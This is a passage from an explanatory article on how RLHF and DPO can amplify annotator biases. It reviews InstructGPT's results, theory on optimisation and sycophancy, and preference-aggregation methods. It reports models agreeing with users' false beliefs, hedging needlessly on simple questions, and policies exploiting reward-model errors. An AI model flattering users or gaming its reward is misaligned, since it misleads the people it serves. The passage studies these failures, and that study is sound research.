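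Human raters judged the SFT model the least toxic of the three, but they also liked its continuations least and found them least plausible. The researchers suspected that it was producing very short or broken text, so a low toxicity score can be a sign of a poor answer.

The researchers also tested for social bias, meaning stereotypes about groups of people, which is a different thing from annotator bias. Both of their tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, use pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, a mechanic calls a customer to report that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences and calculated the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

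H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is one sentence's share of the pair's combined probability. An even split gives the maximum of 1 bit. A split of 79 to 21 gives about 0.74, and a split of 89 to 11 gives about 0.50. The researchers treated higher entropy as less bias.

By this measure, preference training did not reduce bias. The largest GPT-3 averaged 0.735 on Winogender and the largest InstructGPT 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, the figures were 0.410 and 0.413. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT had lower entropy than GPT-3 on both tests, which counts as more bias.

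Entropy is a crude measure of stereotyping, however, because a model that strongly favoured the less stereotyped sentence in every pair would also score badly. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the direction of the bias and concluded that the models became more certain of their choices when instructed, whether or not those choices were stereotypical.

The other models' scores suggest that fine-tuning in general tends to increase certainty. On Winogender, the SFT model averaged 0.503 and the model trained with PPO alone averaged 0.618. PPO-ptx, which adds ordinary text to the PPO training, scored at GPT-3's level. InstructGPT may therefore match GPT-3 on these tests largely because its training included some of GPT-3's original data.

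### Losses on academic tests

PPO lowered the models' scores on standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with training a model to do what people want. They worried that a large loss would encourage developers to use models without such training.

The tests with clear losses included HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage), SQuAD v2 (answering questions about a text, some of which have no answer in it), DROP (questions that require reasoning over a paragraph, often with numbers) and translation from French to English. Here are the results for the largest models, without worked examples in the prompt. Each test has its own scoring method, and higher is better:

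| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Mixing ordinary text into the training more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag. It recovered about four fifths of the loss on SQuAD v2 and about two thirds in translation, but very little on DROP. The SFT model did almost as badly on DROP, so imitation alone seems enough to cause most of that loss. With worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuAD v2 and came within two points of it on DROP.

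InstructGPT seemed to generalise to tasks that were rare in its fine-tuning data. It could often answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in languages other than English. The researchers illustrated this with examples but did not measure it. In one example, the model responded to a request in Swedish for a story about a time-travelling frog with a story mostly in English.

### Would other people agree?

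InstructGPT might have learned only the quirks of its roughly 40 annotators, so the researchers tested in two ways whether other people also liked its answers.

A separately hired group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the annotators who had produced it.

The researchers also tested whether the reward model generalised to new annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each group left out in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward models kept almost nine tenths of their advantage over chance with unfamiliar annotators.

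Both results are good evidence that InstructGPT wasn't merely fitted to the preferences of the people who supplied its training data. The small drop in accuracy suggests that most of what a reward model learns isn't particular to those people, though some of it is.

These results are much weaker evidence about wider populations. The held-out annotators were unscreened, but they came from the same two suppliers as the original team. All five groups in the reward model test came from the original team, which the researchers had screened and trained.

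Neither test would detect a bias that all of these annotators shared, and such a bias would also keep agreement rates high. If every annotator overrated long answers, a reward model trained on four groups would learn to favour length, which would help it predict the fifth group's choices. The held-out annotators would also approve of the longer answers.

The comparison with GPT-3 is also too coarse to reveal subtle differences in taste. People from very different backgrounds would presumably prefer an explanation of the moon landing to a list of further requests. Contentious requests were fairly rare, as annotators classified 11.2% of the test prompts as asking for opinionated content and 0.8% as asking for a moral judgement. Two populations could therefore disagree sharply about those answers with little effect on the overall win rate.

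OpenAI concluded only that the models had not solely overfitted to the training annotators' preferences. In its announcement, it acknowledged that InstructGPT is biased towards the cultural values of English-speaking people. A direct test would need judges from other populations or a comparison of models' answers with opinion surveys. Later researchers made such comparisons.

### The cannonball and the pumpkin

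Ouyang and colleagues give one example of a preference that may have passed from the annotation process to the model. They asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The answer began with the claim that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result. Next came a list of factors, including the cannonball's size, weight and density and the pumpkin's material, and only then the possibility that the pumpkin might fall over, crack or be obliterated. The researchers note that the pumpkin would very likely explode.

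The InstructGPT researchers suspected that this kind of hedging arose partly from their instruction to annotators to reward epistemic humility. Annotators may have tended to favour answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned the same preference.

This account is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They do not report whether annotators ranked hedged answers above direct ones of similar quality, whether the reward model scored a hedged version of an answer higher, or whether hedging became more common during reinforcement learning. They chose the cannonball prompt to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common the problem was.

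Other answers in the paper offer a little more evidence. InstructGPT's replies about the cannonball, shoplifting and a nonsensical question on eating socks all open with "There is no", followed by a disclaimer. Asked for a simple explanation of the "anxiety lump" that people feel under stress, the annotator immediately named a cause, muscular tension in the throat. InstructGPT's answer begins with a statement that a variety of factors may be involved. If annotators usually wrote such direct answers, imitation would be an unlikely source of the hedging, and the preference stage a more likely one. But these are only a handful of answers, mostly to prompts the researchers chose to make a point.

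Even if the suspected cause is right, it isn't clear that the annotators were biased. Annotators who preferred cautious answers to questions with real uncertainty were following instructions. Preferring a long list of caveats to a plain answer about a pumpkin is more than humility requires, and it conflicts with the instruction in the final evaluations to mark down rambling answers. Annotators may have applied the instruction about caution too broadly, or the reward model may have learned a sound preference from hard questions and extended it to easy ones. Either would produce the same pumpkin answer.

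When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories, which it attributed to unnamed experts. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model had little opportunity to learn to challenge false premises because few training prompts contained them. The answer resembles sycophancy because it goes along with a user's mistake, but preference training can't have been the original source of the behaviour, since GPT-3 also accepted the premise and produced a passage about tasting "the essence of enlightenment". Preference training had failed to remove the behaviour in this case.

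The researchers thought that adversarial data collection could greatly reduce both faults. In this method, annotators search for prompts that produce bad answers, and the developers add those prompts to the training data with corrected judgements.

### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of several groups. The annotators followed instructions from the company paying them, so their rankings are not necessarily what they would have chosen as ordinary users.

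The researchers' own preferences influenced the data through the instructions they gave annotators, and the model's hedging may be an example of this. They say more research is needed on how different instructions and interfaces affect annotators' choices and, in turn, the model.

Customers influenced the model by deciding which tasks it was trained on. A customer's goals can also differ from those of its users. For example, Ouyang and colleagues describe a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible. Annotators had no way to account for such differences. The customers also came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees, so they did not represent everyone who uses language models or is affected by them.

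The researchers aimed to show that the method can align a model to a specific group for a specific purpose. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They doubted that any model could satisfy everyone, and suggested training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups. They also questioned whether annotators' average preference is always the right target. For instance, when a text particularly affects a minority, developers might give more weight to annotators from that minority.

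The distinction between these groups matters when trying to correct a model's unwanted habit. Hiring different annotators could help if the habit came from the annotators' own tastes, but would do little if it came from the instructions or the range of prompts.

### Approval as a measure of quality

The experiments mainly tested whether annotators approved of the models' answers, and training had optimised the models for the same annotators' predicted approval. A high win rate shows that the optimisation worked, but it can't show whether the annotators were right to prefer those answers, because a shared bias towards longer or more cautious answers would also raise the win rate.

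As a precaution, the researchers used prompts from new customers and had people judge the answers, so a policy that had merely exploited errors in the reward model would have done badly. They also told annotators in the final evaluations to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, which makes the test somewhat different from the training target. But Ouyang and colleagues did not adjust the win rates for length, although Stiennon and colleagues had done so for summaries. The customers who wrote the prompts also never judged the answers, so nobody knows how often annotators misread what a customer wanted.

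The more specific measures show that a model can win annotators' approval while getting worse at something people care about. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model by a wide margin, although the SFT models invented information about half as often. They also liked the PPO and PPO-ptx models about equally, although the largest PPO model scored 16 points lower on SQuAD v2. Neither case proves that annotators were biased. InstructGPT's answers may have been better in ways that outweighed the invented information, and customers rarely asked for the kind of reading exercise that SQuAD v2 contains.

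InstructGPT's improvement at following instructions was large, and it was what OpenAI's customers most needed. It appears even in measures that leave little room for taste, such as keeping to explicit limits. The experiments could not show whether the model also picked up annotators' biases, because the researchers did not track features such as length, hedging or agreement with the user from the rankings through to the finished model.

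The models OpenAI deployed in January 2022 used the same human feedback but a slightly different training method, so these results don't describe them exactly. According to freeCodeCamp, a programming education site, many of the techniques InstructGPT pioneered later became a core part of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

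## What theory says about bias under optimisation

The InstructGPT experiments could not show whether annotators' biases reached the finished model. Theory can narrow the question, because the objective that RLHF maximises has an exact solution. Researchers have used it to work out when a bias in annotators' choices leads to a biased reward, and what optimisation does to a bias that the reward model has learned.

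### The best policy for a given reward

Without InstructGPT's extra term for pretraining text, the objective for a single prompt x is

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))],

taken over the policy's answers y. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out how to find its maximum. Since r is the same as β log(exp(r/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

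−β × average of log[π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The quantities π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) do not generally sum to 1 over all possible answers, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective now equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*. Its probabilities are the starting model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that they sum to 1.

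Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Annotators who see one answer of each kind choose the agreeing one in 62% of comparisons. A well-fitted reward model then scores agreement about 0.5 points higher, since log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. With β = 1, agreement gets a weight of 0.3 × e^0.5 = 0.49 and correction keeps its weight of 0.7, so the best policy agrees 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.70) = 41% of the time. A smaller β makes the effect much larger:

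| β | Factor applied to the odds of agreement | Agreement rate of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% |

At β = 0.25, the model agrees with the false belief more often than the annotators chose agreement. The exaggeration comes from optimisation rather than the reward model. Optimisation multiplies the starting odds of agreement by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β, here the fourth power, so a modest majority for agreement in the annotators' choices becomes a strong tendency to agree in the model.

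Optimisation also amplifies annotators' preferences by the same arithmetic when they are right. If 62% of comparisons had favoured the correction, agreement would have fallen from 30% to 5% at β = 0.25.

InstructGPT's β was 0.02, so the exponent is 50 and the best policy's agreement rate is almost 100%. A real training run can stop long before it reaches that rate, so the formula is more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size.

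### When training makes a behaviour more common

In practice, agreeing answers vary in score, and so do corrections. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a rule that covers this case. A large β in their paper means strong optimisation. Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so this section writes 1/β where they write β.

Let g(x, y) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Moving from the starting model to the best policy changes the average of g by

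Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

where Cov₀ is the covariance across the starting model's answers. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when this covariance is positive, that is, when answers with the behaviour have larger weights exp(r/β) on average than answers without it. The rule holds for any measurable behaviour, such as hedging or length, and for any reward, whatever its source.

For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the change is

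p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x).

Here p is the starting model's rate of the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. In the example with β = 1, the formula gives an increase of 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.65 − 1) / 1.19 = 0.11, from 30% to 41%.

The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the starting model always or never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy to amplify. But this protection weakens under strong optimisation. A model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at β = 0.25 and 60% of the time at β = 0.1.

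When optimisation is weak, meaning β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the behaviour − mean reward without it) / β.

The direction now depends only on which group of answers has the higher average reward, which is much easier to check than the full covariance. In the example with β = 10, the predicted rise is 1.05 percentage points and the exact rise is 1.06.

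Under strong optimisation, the average reward of each kind of answer is not enough to predict the result, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where every agreeing answer scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. If a tenth of corrections score 3, corrections average only 0.3. With a starting model that again agrees 30% of the time, agreement rises to 34% at β = 2, as the averages predict, but falls to 7% at β = 0.5, because the corrections that score 3 now get most of the weight. Sycophancy can also grow when corrections score better on average, if a few agreeing answers have very high scores.

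Best-of-N selection has a similar rule. The developer draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. An answer wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(N−1), and it could be any of the N draws. Selection therefore changes the average of g by

N × Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)).

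This formula is exact for best-of-N, whereas PPO only approximates the best policy π*. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of a reward gap doesn't matter if nothing else separates the answers. In the two-answer example, best-of-4 picks a correction only when all four draws are corrections, so it agrees 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. The rate would be the same if agreement scored higher by 0.005 instead of 0.5. With real answers, other differences in quality would usually outweigh such a small gap.

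### From annotators' choices to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues then ask which annotator preferences produce a reward gap. For a given prompt, they define B as the average log odds that annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, with each pair of answers weighted by how often the starting model would produce it. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators' choices correctly, and the reward model has enough data and flexibility to fit them, the mean reward gap equals B. Weak optimisation then increases sycophancy on that prompt exactly when B is positive.

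B can be negative even if annotators choose agreement more than half the time. Suppose that four fifths of the agreeing answers are tactful and win 65% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other fifth are blatantly wrong and win only 5%. Annotators choose agreement in 53% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are −0.09, because the log odds of a 5% win rate are much further from zero than those of a 65% win rate. How often annotators prefer agreeing answers is therefore an imperfect guide to what the reward model will learn.

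If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, the guarantee weakens. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean reward gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices between an agreeing and a correcting answer, and all the choice probabilities, true and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. With probabilities between 10% and 90%, an average error of 4.5 percentage points reduces the bound to zero when B is 0.5. The gap may still be positive, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. In one artificial set of four answers, B is 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07.

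Annotators who favour whatever view the user expressed can produce a positive B without leaning to one side of a debate. They would reward opposite answers to users with opposite beliefs, so recruiting annotators with balanced opinions wouldn't remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour sycophantic answers because they like answers that feel supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shared misconceptions should be most common when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. The researchers therefore conjecture that using separate people for the two jobs, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, would reduce sycophancy, but they do not test this.

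The comparisons alone don't contain enough information to estimate the bias and subtract it. *BA-DPO* (2026) models each annotator as adding a personal amount to the log odds of answers with a given feature. If one annotator adds 0.7 for agreement and another adds 0.3, we can estimate the difference of 0.4 from the data, provided enough comparisons link the annotators. But moving the shared part from the annotators to the reward leaves the probability of every judgement unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data whether agreeing answers are really 0.5 points better or the annotators are on average biased by 0.5.

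Annotators are quite likely to share biases in practice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they work under shared conditions, which can push their judgements in the same direction. Separating bias from quality takes outside evidence, such as fact-checking the answers.

### Why direct preference optimisation inherits the bias

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the formula for the best policy for the reward:

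r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and its probabilities reveal what that reward is. The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the usual loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

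loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)]).

Minimising this loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with larger adjustments for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

DPO fits the same preferences under the same assumption, so it has the same bias. If annotators choose agreement 62% of the time, the loss is lowest when the implied scores differ by 0.5. This difference requires the policy's odds of agreeing to grow by a factor of exp(0.5/β), as in RLHF. At β = 0.25, the policy again agrees 76% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used a default β of 0.1, which would give 98%, and 0.5 for summarisation, which would give 54%.

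In the DPO paper's experiments, DPO often did better than PPO. On a task where a sentiment classifier provided the true reward, DPO earned more reward for the same drift from the starting model. The researchers also used both methods to train models on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. With a simple instruction, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers also told it to value conciseness. A method that gets closer to the theoretical optimum should also get closer to the amplified bias that theory predicts.

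DPO and PPO are equivalent only at the ideal optimum. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO keeps producing new ones for the reward model to score. They can therefore differ on prompts and answers unlike those in the comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to such cases.

### How often the reward favours agreement

These results assume an idealised process in which the reward model is trained on unlimited comparisons and can give any answer any score, and optimisation reaches the best policy exactly. In practice, a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt also changes its answers to others. Strong optimisation can also exploit the reward model's errors, as experiments on overoptimisation have found. The theory gives the conditions for amplification, but how often real reward models and policies meet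 them has to be measured.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing benchmarks, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is..."), and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, which had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

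On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

The measurement has some weaknesses. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in style, and the researchers did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone could therefore appear to favour agreement. Not every prompt contains a clear false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Because the researchers tested only the reward models, the results don't show whether the gaps came from annotators' preferences or from errors in learning them.

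They next tested whether the reward gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They split the prompts by whether sycophantic answers had the higher average reward, then applied best-of-N to a different model, a version of Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where sycophantic answers had the higher reward and less common on the others.

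Part of this result follows from the mathematics, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. The useful finding is that a gap measured on artificially prompted answers carried over to answers that another model gave without such instructions. The researchers also found that a Llama model trained with PPO was more sycophantic across all the prompts than the model it started from. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence about the cause because the PPO model was a published checkpoint that they had not trained against the rewards they measured.

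### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They consider all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model does, and look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF optimum. It turns out to be the best policy for a slightly different reward, which subtracts a penalty λ from every answer that endorses the false belief:

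λ = max(0, β log(m₁ / m₀)).

In the two-answer example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 30%. If the reward already favours correction enough to reduce agreement, λ is zero and training continues as usual.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. A single penalty for all prompts is more practical, but it holds agreement steady only on average, so agreement could still rise on some prompts. Both versions are designed to stop training from adding sycophancy, not to remove any the starting model already had.

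The penalty requires detecting when a user holds a false belief and when an answer endorses it. This is hard when the belief is implicit or the answer endorses it through selective framing, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

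*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated features that are imperfect signs of quality, and that correcting for one can shift optimisation towards the others. For example, a policy that can no longer earn reward by agreeing with users might instead praise them for asking.

### One score for annotators who disagree

So far, the 62% could describe a group of identical annotators who each choose agreement 62% of the time, or a divided group in which 62% always choose it. The reward model learns the same gap in either case, because its input doesn't identify who made each choice.

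Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a comparison but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criteria they had in mind or a lapse of attention.

Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B, and everyone always chooses their favourite. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. But if A is worth 1 point more than B to each person in the majority and 10 points less to each person in the minority, B is better by 3.4 points on average. The comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. Optimisation then widens the majority's advantage. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the best policy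 at β = 0.25 gives A 84% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on the users' feedback makes the assistant mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

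When there are more than two answers, the reward model can score one answer highest even though a majority prefers another answer to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. In one of their examples, annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. A majority prefers A to each alternative, and A also has the highest average value. But A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 65%, the average of 40% against A and 90% against C. The reward model therefore scores B highest, though it would score A above B if the data didn't include C.

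*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda voting, which can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. The weakness depends on several people judging the same pairs. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that RLHF does select such a winner if a single person judges each pair. No other answer can then match the winner's perfect record. But which answer wins every comparison may depend on who happened to judge which pair.

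Borda voting also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants A to win can rank its main rival, B, below an answer that is obviously worse. This lowers B's average score and helps A.

Disagreement doesn't always distort the result. If the variation in annotators' opinions has the same shape for every answer, the reward model generally ranks answers by their average value. Slight preferences may also produce less consistent choices than strong ones. Suppose the 60% who slightly prefer A choose it only 55% of the time, while the 40% who strongly prefer B choose it 95% of the time. A then wins 35% of comparisons, so B gets the higher score.

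### Alternatives and their costs

The obvious remedy is to ask annotators to rate how much they value each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to such ratings would recover the average value. But Ziegler and colleagues had found that good annotators use a rating scale differently from one another. Averaging also gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

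No method can always recover people's average preference from comparisons alone. If half of a population values B at 3 points more than A and the other half values it at 1 point less, B is better on average. If half of a second population values B at 1 point more and the other half at 3 points less, A is better on average. When everyone chooses their favourite, both populations split evenly, so no amount of comparison data can tell them apart.

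Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting disagreement instead. In distributional preference learning, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, and developers can avoid answers that some people would score very low. The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers in which half the labels reflected helpfulness and half harmlessness, with nothing in the reward model's input to show which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One version of the new method reduced this to 13% when the researchers rated answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores. Without this cautious scoring, the same version did worse than the ordinary reward model, at 32%. With it, accuracy at predicting which answer was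 more helpful fell from 68% to 66%. The researchers did not train a policy with any of these reward models.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a search for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the three-answer example, that policy would choose A if there were no limit on its distance from the starting model.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare it with RLHF, which they describe as training for a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the trained policy delivers, in the worst case. They assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model and that values lie between 0 and 1. The results depend on how consistently people choose the answer they value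 more. Call this consistency κ. (Their paper uses β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about κ/2, and Nash learning achieves this limit. At κ = 5, where people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, Nash learning guarantees about 39% of the best achievable average. If nothing limits how far the model drifts from the starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about κ. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with κ, and it has no upper bound if developers sample answers in a way that makes some pairings more likely than others. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. These are worst cases, so they don't show that RLHF does badly with typical users.

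A policy can do well on average and still serve one group of users badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that responds differently to different groups and extends the Nash guarantee to each of them. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

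Developers would have to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, both in training and in use. The number of comparisons required also grows as the smallest group's share of users shrinks. If a group shares a misconception, a policy tailored to its preferences could reinforce that misconception.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalisation and Nash learning among several ways to make the method of combining preferences explicit, but says that some of this work is not yet settled practice. These methods do little about a bias that annotators share. If annotators in every group prefer a response that agrees with a false belief to one that corrects it 62% of the time, an agreeing policy beats a correcting one in every group, and Nash learning will move as far towards agreement as its limit on drift allows.

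## What recorded preferences reward

Some of the preference comparisons that developers use for training are public, so researchers can look for annotator bias in them without recruiting anyone. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer an annotator chose. This work became the usual explanation for sycophancy in AI assistants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the same dataset and two others, and concluded that annotators' preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where the user deserves agreement.

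### Finding patterns in old comparisons

Studies of what recorded preferences reward start with pairs of answers and a record of which one the annotator chose. Researchers label both answers for features such as politeness or agreement with the user. They usually use a language model to do this because there are too many pairs to label by hand. They then count how often the chosen answer has more of a feature than the rejected one, or fit a statistical model that predicts the choice from many features at once.

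The result is an association between a feature and the choices in one dataset, and a reward model trained on that dataset can learn the same association.

Answers that agree with the user may also be friendlier or better written, so the association doesn't show why annotators chose as they did. A statistical model can adjust only for the features that the researchers labelled.

The association also does not show how the trained model will behave. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) therefore measured sycophancy in the models themselves at each stage of training.

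If both answers flatter the user, the annotator's choice contains no information about flattery. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators expressed. Its method also identifies features automatically, so it can find preferences that nobody thought to look for, whereas Sharma's and Bhattacharjee's teams both decided in advance which features to label.

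### The study behind the usual account

Sharma and colleagues first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27% (for Llama 2). When users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

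All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the comparisons. They randomly sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness, humour and agreement with the user. For each feature, GPT-4 picked one answer or rated the two about equal.

The researchers then predicted the annotators' choices with a logistic regression:

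P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature. This is in effect a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score is the weighted sum of its features. The regression was Bayesian, which means it started from an assumption and updated it with the data. It assumed that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, so a feature needed a lot of evidence to get a large weight.

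No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A feature that strong has a weight of about 0.24 and gives an otherwise equal answer a 56% chance of winning. Two such features give it a 62% chance. All the features together predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out comparisons, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

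Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the features that best predicted which response people preferred. This held when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time and when they removed other features from the regression, although an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. People were also more likely to prefer truthful responses, other things being equal.

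There are two reasons to be careful about the result on agreement. First, the label is broad. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", once for those the user had stated and once for those the user had implied. This includes answers that aren't sycophantic, such as vegetarian recipes for a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas. Second, the researchers combined the effects of the stated and implied versions because the regression could not separate them reliably, which may have helped agreement rank above features with only one label.

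The second is that the formula's weight for agreement is fixed, so it assumes that annotators value agreement equally whether the user is right or wrong. If they rewarded agreement only when the user was right, the average weight would still be positive. The separate weight for truthfulness doesn't solve this, because it doesn't let the value of agreement depend on whether the user is right.

### What happened when the researchers optimised

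Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. The reward model's training data, which included HH-RLHF, combined human judgements of helpfulness with an AI model's judgements of harmlessness, so its scores did not reflect human choices alone.

For best-of-N selection, the researchers sampled up to 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As N grew, the selected answers became less likely to follow the user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy, and less likely to repeat the user's mistakes.

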